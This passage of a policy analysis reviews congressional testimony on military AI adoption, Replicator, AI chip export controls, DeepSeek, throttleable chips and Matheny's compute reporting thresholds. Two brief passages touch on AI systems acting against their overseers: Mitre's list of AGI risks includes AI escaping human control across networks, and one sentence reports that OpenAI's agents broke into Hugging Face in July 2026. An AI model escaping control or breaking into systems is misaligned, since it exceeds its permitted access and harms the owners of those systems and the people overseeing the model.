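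A year later, Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Chinese military had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024 (*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). He added that China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labelling data the previous year, against less than $100 million by the United States. These figures are consistent with what Scharre assumed, but a contract doesn't guarantee a working system, and Scale sells data services to the Pentagon. C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) reported similar complaints from a House panel that included Scale's Alexandr Wang. Companies that want contracts are well placed to see procurement delays, but they also gain if Congress removes those delays.

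In March, Scharre asked Congress to help the Pentagon move fast, experiment, work with companies that don't usually sell to it, and take risks, but he didn't name a rule to repeal or an amount to spend. He was more specific when the chairman, Jack Reed, asked about the Pentagon's technology strategy. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he said the Pentagon's list of 14 critical technologies was "a shopping list" and not a set of priorities. One senior official had put robotics and AI first, and another had put hypersonic missiles and directed energy first. Scharre wanted a published, repeatable method that ranked technologies partly by their rate of growth.

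### The Replicator programme

Scharre's October 2023 testimony concerned Replicator, a test of whether the Pentagon could move quickly. The plan, announced two months earlier, was to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. In *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, Scharre (2023) called this necessary to reverse a "death spiral" in which each new ship or aircraft costs more and the military buys fewer of them.

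Most of his evidence came from Ukraine, which was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial ones. Ukrainian crews often didn't shoot down Russia's Orlan-10 drones, which cost around $100,000 each, because the missiles they needed were scarcer than the drones. This evidence is about numbers and price, so it would support buying cheap drones even if the AI in them were mediocre.

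He expected the Pentagon's own habits to slow its adoption of AI. Its buying system tends to add requirements that make equipment too expensive to lose. In Iraq and Afghanistan the military quickly fielded armoured vehicles and equipment against roadside bombs, but the Secretary of Defense had to intervene personally in each case. Outside protests and lawsuits also delayed a $10 billion cloud-computing contract called JEDI by three and a half years, and the Pentagon then scrapped it.

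The other witnesses accepted the need for speed but doubted parts of the plan. In the House Armed Services Committee's printed hearing record, *Can It Work?* (2024), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said that matching China in numbers was the wrong aim in a war near China's coast, where China could produce targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. He wanted varied drones that commanders could combine in ways China had not planned for. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute said that getting a decision and money took almost eight years before the 11-year clock started.

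Seth Moulton asked Scharre when Replicator would give the United States what Ukraine already had. Scharre said it would not do so on any current timeline, because Ukraine was fielding tens of thousands of drones and Replicator's target was lower. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, after the deadline had passed, that the programme had fallen short of its goal.

### Chips, evaluations and licensing

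Scharre did not propose export controls on chips, evaluations of frontier models or model licensing in his October 2023 or March 2024 statement, or in his spoken answers at either hearing.

He touched on these subjects indirectly a few times. In October he said that "export control barriers are killing us", but he meant American arms rules that hamper sharing with allies. His example was the Ghost Bat, a drone that Boeing developed in Australia. Australians feared that if the US military modified it, those rules would stop them from getting the improved version. He also wanted troops and developers to test drones together, though the purpose was to learn how to use them.

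When Mark Kelly asked in March how AI should fit into national strategy, Scharre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that American AI technology was reaching China within 18 to 24 months and that the best models had gone open source. He overstated the problem, since Meta gave its models away but OpenAI and Google kept their best ones closed. He said the country should protect its "crown jewels" but did not say how. The only rules he proposed for AI companies or users concerned disinformation. When Kirsten Gillibrand asked about foreign interference in elections, he suggested requiring labels on AI-generated content and a law like California's that makes people disclose when they are using a bot.

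Scharre has gone much further outside Congress. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), he described a contest over data, compute, talent and institutions, and saw compute as a point of leverage because a few companies in a few friendly countries dominate advanced chipmaking. In a June 2023 Foreign Policy article, *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming*, he argued that governments could regulate the most powerful models through the hardware needed to train them.

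Scharre made the argument most fully in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, which CNAS published in the same month as his Senate appearance. He estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers might train models with about 1,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. He also estimated that better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of training a model of any given ability about 1,000-fold in five years. A few rich companies would therefore train the most capable models, but others would later match those models at much lower cost. Chip controls slow these later developers, because a developer limited to old chips benefits only from better algorithms. Scharre thought these controls would work better alongside rules on trained models, which take far less compute to run than to train.

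His own estimate of falling costs complicates this approach. If a rule covers models above a fixed amount of compute, a dangerous model may fall below the limit within a few years. If regulators lower the limit to catch it, they have to supervise many more developers. Such controls delay the danger, and their value depends on what governments do in the meantime.

Scharre's public writing and testimony can fit together. If technology spreads this fast, it makes sense both to use it quickly and to slow its spread to rivals. The committees' remit probably explains some of the omission, since armed services committees don't normally write the rules on commercial chip exports. But Matheny asked for chip controls and reporting of large training runs at a similar appearance in April 2023, so Scharre could have raised the subject.

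### Jim Mitre on AI and cyber operations

On 25 March 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee heard from Jim Mitre, who ran RAND's work on global and emerging risks. He talked about AGI where Scharre had talked about procurement. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of humans. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he said that AGI would create five problems for national security:

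- One country might suddenly get a decisive weapon, such as a cyber attack so complete that the victim could not strike back.
- AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, in favour of whoever put it to use best.
- It might coach people without expertise in making dangerous weapons.
- It might escape human control and act on its own across computer networks.
- The race to build it might itself cause a war, through miscalculation or a pre-emptive attack.

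Mitre agreed with Scharre that adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it first, a view he based on the history of military innovation. Scharre wanted the Pentagon to buy what companies already sold, but Mitre thought its main gap was in anticipating what AI would be able to do in two to five years. He wanted officials to follow the technology closely, operators to experiment with it, and the government to prepare plans for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

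Mitre also asked for benchmarks of what new models could do in cyber operations or in helping a novice design a bioweapon, since developers released them "with no user manual". Scharre had not called for such evaluations. Mitre spoke approvingly of export controls in passing, and when Jacky Rosen asked about guardrails, he deferred to the government on whether to regulate.

His fourth problem has looked less speculative since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. His own advice does little to address the fifth. When the chairman, Mike Rounds, said that the United States could not slow down, Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that it should stay at the forefront. Good intelligence and emergency plans might prevent some panic in a crisis, but they don't slow the race.

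### Haste, accidents and escalation

Critics of faster adoption worry that a military in a hurry will field systems it doesn't understand. Richard McCormick raised this after the October 2023 hearing, asking Clark and Greenwalt in writing whether the Pentagon could establish the safety of thousands of drones within two years. In the House Armed Services Committee record, Clark replied that it could, but that testing might be Replicator's biggest challenge. He wrote that fielding systems at this scale would depend partly on "abbreviated testing". He proposed running most tests in simulation and using a few live trials to check the simulation's accuracy. This would save a lot of time, but a simulation mainly finds the failures that its designers thought to include.

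The other worry is escalation. Rounds said in March 2025 that a ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile. Tadross said that keeping a person in every decision reduces speed, and that some defensive systems already act on their own when certain triggers occur. If both sides automate more decisions to gain speed, their machines could exchange fire before anyone has decided to fight.

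In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre described how American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot was not a rushed system, which suggests that slow procurement doesn't guarantee safety. He also compared future conflicts to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped to drive prices down within minutes. Nobody can stop a war the way an exchange can halt trading. In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the real danger of an AI arms race was that countries who believed they were in a race would deploy unsafe systems, not that they would fall behind.

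That is hard to reconcile with what Scharre told senators five years later, that "the only question is whether the United States also competes or falls behind". The best explanation is that delay has different causes. Years spent waiting for a budget line or fighting a lawsuit add nothing to safety, so the Pentagon could cut them and still test thoroughly. Scharre made a similar point in October 2023, when he admitted to a "genuine tension" between moving fast and having the right procedures. He was talking about contracts, and said it was fine to buy some equipment without planning to keep it for 20 or 30 years. This works for a cheap drone but less well for software that advises a commander in a crisis, where testing takes time and a rival who skips it may deploy first.

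Scharre has looked to agreements between governments to address that problem. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), he and Michael Horowitz proposed measures such as an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 deal that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. They also suggested that nuclear powers commit to keeping people in control of nuclear launches. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the drones and cyber tools that Scharre had urged the Pentagon to field faster.

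## Export controls on AI chips

Four of the five witnesses told Congress that the United States should keep its best AI chips out of China. Scharre, the fifth, did not discuss the subject in his testimony but has argued for the same policy in print. The United States had been restricting chip sales for more than two years when most of this testimony took place, so both the witnesses and their critics could cite the results of those restrictions.

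### How the government restricts a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export control rules. A typical rule describes a product by its technical properties and lists the countries, buyers or uses for which a seller needs a licence. BIS then grants or refuses each application. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that suppliers need permission to deal with. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can restrict goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. Sellers who break the rules face fines and prosecution.

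The rules of 7 October 2022 covered advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *DeepSeek*, Allen's written statement of 8 April 2025, explains why the chip rule worked badly for a year. The rule covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Slow interconnects waste much of the chips' processing power in a large training run. Officials expected the rule to block Nvidia's A100 and forthcoming H100, leaving Chinese buyers with the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the thresholds.

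Nvidia already designed its chips so that it could work around defects after manufacture, which gave it a quick way to adapt them to the export controls. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow the links between chips without reducing their processing power, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 degraded for the same purpose. Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the meantime, though it is unclear how much of that came from these two chips.

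Chipmaking machines are harder to control because a factory needs so many kinds. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns, and other tools etch, coat and inspect the silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and China has never received one. BIS bars some of the other tools from all of China but restricts the rest only for certain buyers or uses, so one Chinese factory can lawfully buy a tool that another can't.

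In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, to its export controls. According to Hendrix and Lennett, Allen told the House panel that this memory makes up about half the dollar value of an Nvidia AI chip. The Foundry Rule of January 2025 made it much harder for Chinese designers to use shell companies to order advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

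### Compute and the countries that supply it

The witnesses' shared argument has four premises: the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of compute, the United States and a few allies control the supply, cutting China off hurts China more than it hurts American companies, and the government can enforce the ban well enough to matter. If any one of these is false, most of the reason for the policy disappears.

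Allen defended the premise about compute at greatest length. In December 2025, he told senators that computing resources were the largest single American advantage over China. He quoted the line "No chip, no AI" from a 2018 report by Tsinghua University in Beijing, and said that without the controls the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. Toner also called access to advanced chips the biggest advantage the United States had. Fist (2025) went further in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, describing the controls as "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity. His source for that claim is a paper he co-wrote at his own institute. He evidently did not think chips alone would settle the race, since the rest of his statement asks for more research, electricity and foreign talent.

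The best evidence of the controls' effects comes from Chinese companies. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the most severe problem was limited computing resources. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. Allen used Liang's remark at both of his 2025 hearings, Fist quoted it in April, and Toner referred to Liang's views in May, so three witnesses were relying on much the same evidence. The remark is credible because DeepSeek had plenty of cash and good engineers. It shows that chips were the company's scarcest input, but not how much better its models would have been with more of them.

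Allen's most persuasive example on supply is Huawei. In mid-2019 it launched the Ascend 910, an AI chip that TSMC made on its 7-nanometre process (a smaller number generally means a more advanced chip). Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. That year the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei could no longer meet demand. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine in 2018 but never received it, and by Allen's account had been unable to advance beyond 7 nanometres for years.

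Allen's April statement was much less reassuring. Industry sources had told him that SMIC had enough older Dutch lithography machines but was short of American tools for etching, coating and inspection. Two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools legally by saying that they would make only older types of chip, and had bought more than they could use in case of future controls. In late 2024, SMIC negotiated to take the surplus. It expected to produce 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. Using all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips would yield millions of chips a year, though Allen thought SMIC was unlikely to do this. He considered Chinese chip production a greater threat to American leadership than DeepSeek.

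Later figures on Huawei seem mixed. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, testified in *AI and the American Dream* in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited an estimate from IFP, where Fist works, that Huawei would produce computing power equal to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who opposes new controls wrote that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

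These numbers are compatible when converted to the same unit. Huawei's pace implies about 1.1 million chips in a year. If each has between a fifth and an eighth of the computing power of Nvidia's best chip, the total is roughly 140,000 to 230,000 Nvidia equivalents, which is at or above the top of IFP's range but only 2 to 3 per cent of American production. Huawei is growing quickly, as Allen warned, but from a very low base.

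### What denial costs each side

Critics say that the controls deprive American companies of sales revenue that would fund research, and give Chinese rivals a protected market. Allen had a good answer on lost sales. He told the House panel that TSMC's capacity limited Nvidia's growth, and that five buyers were waiting for every chip produced. A chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China therefore goes to another buyer, but only as long as the shortage lasts.

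In December Allen extended the argument to chipmaking machines, which he considered the most important thing to control. He argued that the world's demand for chips determines how many machines it buys, so if China can't buy an advanced machine, a factory in Taiwan or the United States will need it. He quoted ASML's finance chief, who told analysts in July 2024 that the company based its forecasts on global demand for wafers and had no separate figure for China. A finance chief has reason to reassure investors, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that ASML still expected about 20 per cent of that year's revenue to come from China. This is consistent with Allen's account, because he said that China was buying fewer advanced tools and more old ones, but it means that ASML has a lot to lose if the controls spread to older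 machines.

The objection about self-reliance is harder to answer. A contributor to Townhall voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact, and he fears the same will happen with chips.

Allen replied that China pursues self-reliance whatever Washington does. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, even though the United States never restricted that equipment. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers and staff who now serve its competitors. A 2024 Bernstein Research study found that the complexity of each part of the chip industry predicted Chinese progress better than the extent of export controls did. Allen also asked senators to imagine selling nuclear submarines to China. The revenue would help American shipyards, but China would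 copy the submarines and keep funding its own.

These examples show that China can catch up without export controls, but not that controls have no effect on how fast it does so. Allen himself conceded some effect. He said the American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 had made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain, though no significant control applied to it at the time. Allen took this as evidence that fear of future controls was enough to prompt such efforts, but that fear had come from American policy.

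The submarine comparison has a different weakness, which is that navies don't write software that runs on only one make of submarine. AI developers do something close to that when they build on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Allen had told the House in April that moving DeepSeek's work to Huawei's equivalent of CUDA would probably take years. Developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to make that effort, so the controls may be helping Huawei by pushing developers to switch.

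But events since then mostly support Allen. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip well beyond anything China could make in quantity. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026 and that none had shipped. Feith thought this might reflect resistance in Beijing as much as American caution, since some officials there may want Chinese developers to depend on Huawei. If he is right, renewed sales would not have won the loyalty that critics of the controls hope for.

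### Notice, stockpiles and smuggling

Allen said that export controls depend on authority, capacity and will. He thought the legal authority was very good but was unhappy with the capacity and the will.

His complaint about the government's will was that it gave companies too much warning. The government let it be known in July 2024 that it would restrict high-bandwidth memory but did not do so until December, and in the meantime Huawei built up a stockpile that would last for years. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* quotes his explanation that some officials want a surprise attack and others want no attack, so they compromise on an "attack without the surprise". One source told him that the surplus tools at SiEn and Pensun came from buying everything possible while it was still legal, which suggests that Chinese firms stockpile even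 without a specific warning.

The United States can't surprise China with new controls if it first spends months consulting Japan and the Netherlands. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, worried that American controls would achieve little if companies in allied countries could sell China the same goods. Allen agreed that allied cooperation takes time. The alternative was to apply the foreign direct product rule to allies' products without their consent, which he said would impose on them heavily and might lead them to redesign their products without American parts. Faster decisions inside Washington would help with a product like memory, where American officials had already made up their minds, but much less with machines that the Dutch and Japanese also make.

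Allen told the panel that BIS's inflation-adjusted budget had fallen since Russia invaded Ukraine, while its work had grown enormously. In his written statement, he described smugglers who had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. He knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but sources told him that it was under way by early 2024. That timing makes sense because Chinese companies had less need for smugglers while Nvidia could sell them H800s.

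Smuggling has probably grown since. Feith cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of all the computing power in the country. In March 2026, federal prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted servers to China through Malaysia.

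A one-third share indicates poor enforcement. But the same estimate implies that China's total stock was equivalent to around two million H100s, and Allen had told senators in December that one American site planned to grow beyond a million chips. On those figures, China was still far behind. Poorly enforced controls can still hold China back, because they raise the cost of each chip and limit how many arrive, even if they don't stop every shipment. None of the four witnesses tried to estimate how much leakage the policy can tolerate.

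### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Many commentators concluded that a Chinese company with few advanced chips had caught up at very little cost, so the export controls had failed. The House Science subcommittee called Allen and Fist to its April hearing to discuss this.

Allen first addressed DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.576 million, calculated from the 2,788,000 H800 chip-hours the company reported, at $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it or the further training after it, so it is not comparable to an American company's whole budget for a model. Allen also reported, without endorsing it, an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that cited anonymous sources. It estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent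 $1.63 billion on servers and owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

Fist avoids that problem by comparing two training runs. V3 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. V3 cost roughly a tenth as much. He checked this against an estimate of Claude's compute and found that training Claude on H800s would have taken about 20,000 chips for three months, compared with 2,000 for V3. He added that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold a year across the industry, and concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" that trend.

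His figures don't support the conclusion. At a fourfold fall per year, costs would drop about 2.5-fold in eight months (4 to the power of two-thirds). V3 was ten times cheaper, so it beat the trend by a factor of about four. At the usual rate, a tenfold cut would have taken about 20 months, which puts DeepSeek roughly a year ahead of the trend. The fourfold rate also includes improvements in chips, whereas Fist's chip counts are based on the same chip for both models. The expected saving from better software alone would be smaller than 2.5-fold, so DeepSeek's lead would be larger.

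Several things could account for part of the gap between V3 and the trend. Anthropic has not published Claude's compute, and if the estimate is double the true figure, V3 beat the trend only twofold. Some companies will always do better than an industry average. DeepSeek may also have saved money by training on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's chairman, said it had reportedly done so with OpenAI's models. Distillation would make a model like V3 cheaper to build for a follower than for a company at the frontier, and chip controls do little to stop it. Fist needed to make some of these arguments, but his footnote goes straight from the fourfold rate to the conclusion.

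His broader point still holds, because it depends on the eight-month lag, not the cost. He said that Sputnik put the Soviet Union ahead, while DeepSeek had matched American models dating from mid-2024. Allen gave the same date for those models.

V3's cost is relevant to the controls. Allen mentioned the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's improvements suit chips with slow links. This is good evidence that DeepSeek really used H800s, and also evidence that the controls shaped what its engineers worked on. A shortage of chips may have taught them to economise, much as the critics say. But DeepSeek published its methods, so a company with ten times as many chips can use them too. Better efficiency reduces the compute needed for a given model, but having more compute is still an advantage.

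The source of DeepSeek's chips matters more than the price. According to Export Compliance Daily, Toner told a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025 that DeepSeek had bought them during a gap in the controls in 2023 and could no longer buy that kind. If so, DeepSeek's case shows what a badly drawn threshold allows but is little evidence about a well-drawn one. Allen was less sure that DeepSeek had obtained all its chips legally. SemiAnalysis claimed that DeepSeek also had at least 10,000 H100s, which no Chinese company has ever been able to buy lawfully. If it does, it would have reason to hide them.

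Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, testifying beside Toner, said that the controls had "utterly been futile up to this point". He argued that loopholes, purchases through third countries and subsidies had let China keep advancing while American firms lost markets. Toner thought the controls would keep working if the government kept and enforced them. The two witnesses agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what China would have achieved with unlimited chips. Allen's guess that China would have built a record-sized cluster is reasonable, but nobody can test it.

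If supporters of the policy attribute every Chinese success to a loophole, no result could count against their position. Toner's account can be tested, because DeepSeek's H800s are aging and she said that the company could not replace them. If a Chinese laboratory matched the best American models for several years using domestic chips, that would be strong evidence that the first premise was wrong, while doing so with smuggled chips would count against the fourth.

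Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagreed at the April hearing, saying that containment would not work and that the United States had to win by innovating faster. Fist told the panel that the country needed to speed up its own progress as well as slow China's.

### Matheny's proposal for chips that can be throttled

Matheny had suggested a more flexible approach in his April 2023 statement to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. He asked for strong controls on leading AI chips and chipmaking machines, "while licensing benign uses of chips that can be remotely throttled if need be". He also listed as a research "moon shot" controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without security safeguards.

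He did not explain how such a chip would work, but engineers have proposed several methods. A chip could contain a protected circuit that checks for a signed permission every few weeks and drops to a low speed if none arrives. It could prove its rough location by replying to a message from a server in a known place, because no signal travels faster than light and a quick reply must come from nearby. A designer could also limit how many chips can connect at full speed, which would prevent large training runs but still let the owner use a few chips for ordinary work.

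This approach would let Washington sell a chip and reverse the sale if officials came to regret it. American firms would keep the revenue, and foreign developers would stay on Nvidia's software. The approach answers the objections about lost sales and self-reliance better than an outright ban does.

Matheny had found that AI lacks intelligence signatures, so an official who licenses a benign use has to trust the buyer's description. SiEn and Pensun, for example, had promised to make only older chips. Throttling is supposed to let officials reverse their decision, but someone must first discover the deception.

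Chinese companies may also refuse to buy a chip that the American government can slow down, and would probably prefer a Huawei chip even if it were slower. So the idea seems best suited to countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where the worry is that chips or computing time will pass to somebody else.

Fist said that security features in current chips could already help to track whether a chip had been smuggled. He warned that these features were vulnerable to physical attack, and to thieves who read secrets from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Physical attacks are a serious concern because the owner of a smuggled chip can keep it in a laboratory for months. Fist wanted NIST and the National Semiconductor Technology Center to work on the weaknesses and the Department of Energy to build highly secure data centres as a pilot. Murdick's doubts in 2023 about safety controls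 in hardware concerned a more ambitious goal, a chip that recognises and blocks dangerous training runs. Nobody has shown that a chip can do this reliably, though finding out where a chip is looks achievable.

The industry resisted even the modest version. Townhall quoted the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the mechanisms in a 2026 bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". At the end of November 2026, according to Eastland, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits. The requirement is weaker than Matheny's throttle, and location-reporting software is easier to defeat than a circuit inside the chip, but the announcement undercuts the claim that tracking isn't feasible.

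### Policy from the diffusion rule to late 2026

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world, leaving a small group of close allies largely free to buy and limiting how much computing power other countries could import. The Trump administration said in May 2025, the month Toner testified, that it would not enforce the rule. Critics included Jensen, who had told the House that the policy did more economic harm than good.

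Feith explained that the withdrawn rule had absorbed the older restrictions on selling chips to Chinese companies outside China. Once the administration stopped enforcing it, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, although Trump had said that China should not have them. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that such sales did need a licence. As with the A800, officials had changed one part of a rule without working out what companies could then do.

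Decisions on individual chips also changed direction. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China with fast memory suited to running models for many users. It allowed the H20 again in July and approved the H200 in December, the month of Allen's Senate testimony. After Beijing threatened to retaliate, BIS also shelved a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Allen had been criticising the Biden administration, but his remark about will applies at least as well to this period.

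The 2022 controls had not stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries over the internet instead of importing them. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to address this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally rescinds the diffusion rule.

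The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's count of chip-hours implies that the final training run of V3 would have taken about five months on 750 chips of the same processing power. A Chinese laboratory could therefore stay just under the limit and still train a model that would have been impressive at the end of 2024, though the model would fall far short of the American frontier of 2026.

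The rule may face trouble in court. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS used to say its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it regulate such rentals. A company challenging the rule could ask why BIS had wanted a new law if it already had the authority.

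Three other bills were closer to passing. They gained support in November 2026 from a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the Commerce Department had investigated for suspected smuggling. The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. According to Eastland, the three measures would do the following:

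- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. (Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described a draft with a permanent ban.) It would also give Congress more oversight of chip exports.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
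- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. Foreign suppliers would need American permission to service restricted machines, where an earlier version had banned servicing outright.

Each bill resembles something the witnesses had asked for. Toner had complained that controls on chipmaking machines were neglected, and Allen thought they were the most important controls. Fist and Matheny had wanted security built into chips. The resemblance doesn't mean that the testimony produced the bills, and the scandal explains their timing far better. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got the Gain AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips.

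On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the three measures into the final defence bill. Neither chamber had yet voted on that version. By mid-November the administration had given technical advice but had not endorsed the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wanted the military spending too much to veto the bill.

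If the Match Act becomes law, American officials will negotiate with allied governments before the administration imposes the controls on foreign companies. Negotiating first may reduce some of the resentment that Allen predicted among allies, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers more time to buy all the machines they can.

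## Reporting to government, customer checks and protection of AI models

Export controls apply when a chip or a machine leaves the country. In early 2023 no federal law required an American company to tell the government if it filled a domestic data centre with advanced chips and trained the most capable model in the world. Matheny proposed reporting rules to fill that gap, and Toner later asked Congress to make such rules permanent. Both also wanted AI companies to protect their models better from theft.

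### Matheny's reporting thresholds

Matheny put numbers on the idea on 19 April 2023, in the statement that also proposed chips the government could throttle. Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report the development or distribution of large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He gave three thresholds as examples:

- more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster
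- more than 10^27 bit operations for a training run
- more than 100 billion parameters for a trained model

The figure 10^27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros, and a model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Matheny did not explain how he chose the thresholds.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. The act also lets the government demand information from companies. An administration could therefore start collecting reports without a new law, and a later one could stop without one too.

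On 22 June Matheny told the House Science Committee that companies should report very large clusters, runs and models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations". In that spoken statement, which the House Science Committee printed, he gave no separate figures for chips or parameters. He seems at first to have cut the compute threshold tenfold, but he had also changed the unit. A bit operation takes account of how long the numbers are, so a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16. Developers commonly trained models with 16-bit numbers, which gives:

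10^27 bit operations ÷ 16 bits per operation ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

Measured the same way, the June threshold was about 1.6 times the April one. With 8-bit numbers, the April figure becomes 1.25 × 10^26, slightly above the June figure of 10^26. Because the June figure falls between the two conversions of the April one, Matheny most likely switched to a simpler unit and rounded.

This assumes that he counted bit operations by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. He probably did, because the chip export rules of October 2022 measured a chip's operations per second in the same way. Circuit designers sometimes count every elementary step inside a multiplication instead, which gives about 256 steps for a 16-bit multiplication. On that reading, the April threshold was only about 4 × 10^24 operations, and he raised it 25-fold in June.

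The choice of unit also affects who has to report. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves its count of bit operations for the same model, and might fall below a limit set in bit operations. Its count of plain operations stays the same, so the June unit is probably better for training runs. Bit operations work better for hardware, since a chip typically does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

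The chip test and the compute test cover different companies. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 with 16-bit numbers, would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^26 operations. Chips rarely run near their peak during training, so the real time would be longer. The A100, the more common chip when Matheny testified, is about a third as fast and would need ten years, and nobody trains a model for that long.

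A university or a drug company could therefore own a reportable cluster for years without starting a reportable training run. A start-up that rented 25,000 H100s could pass 10^26 operations in about 46 days at peak speed, on chips it did not own. The government would need both tests to learn who has the hardware and who is using it to train a large model.

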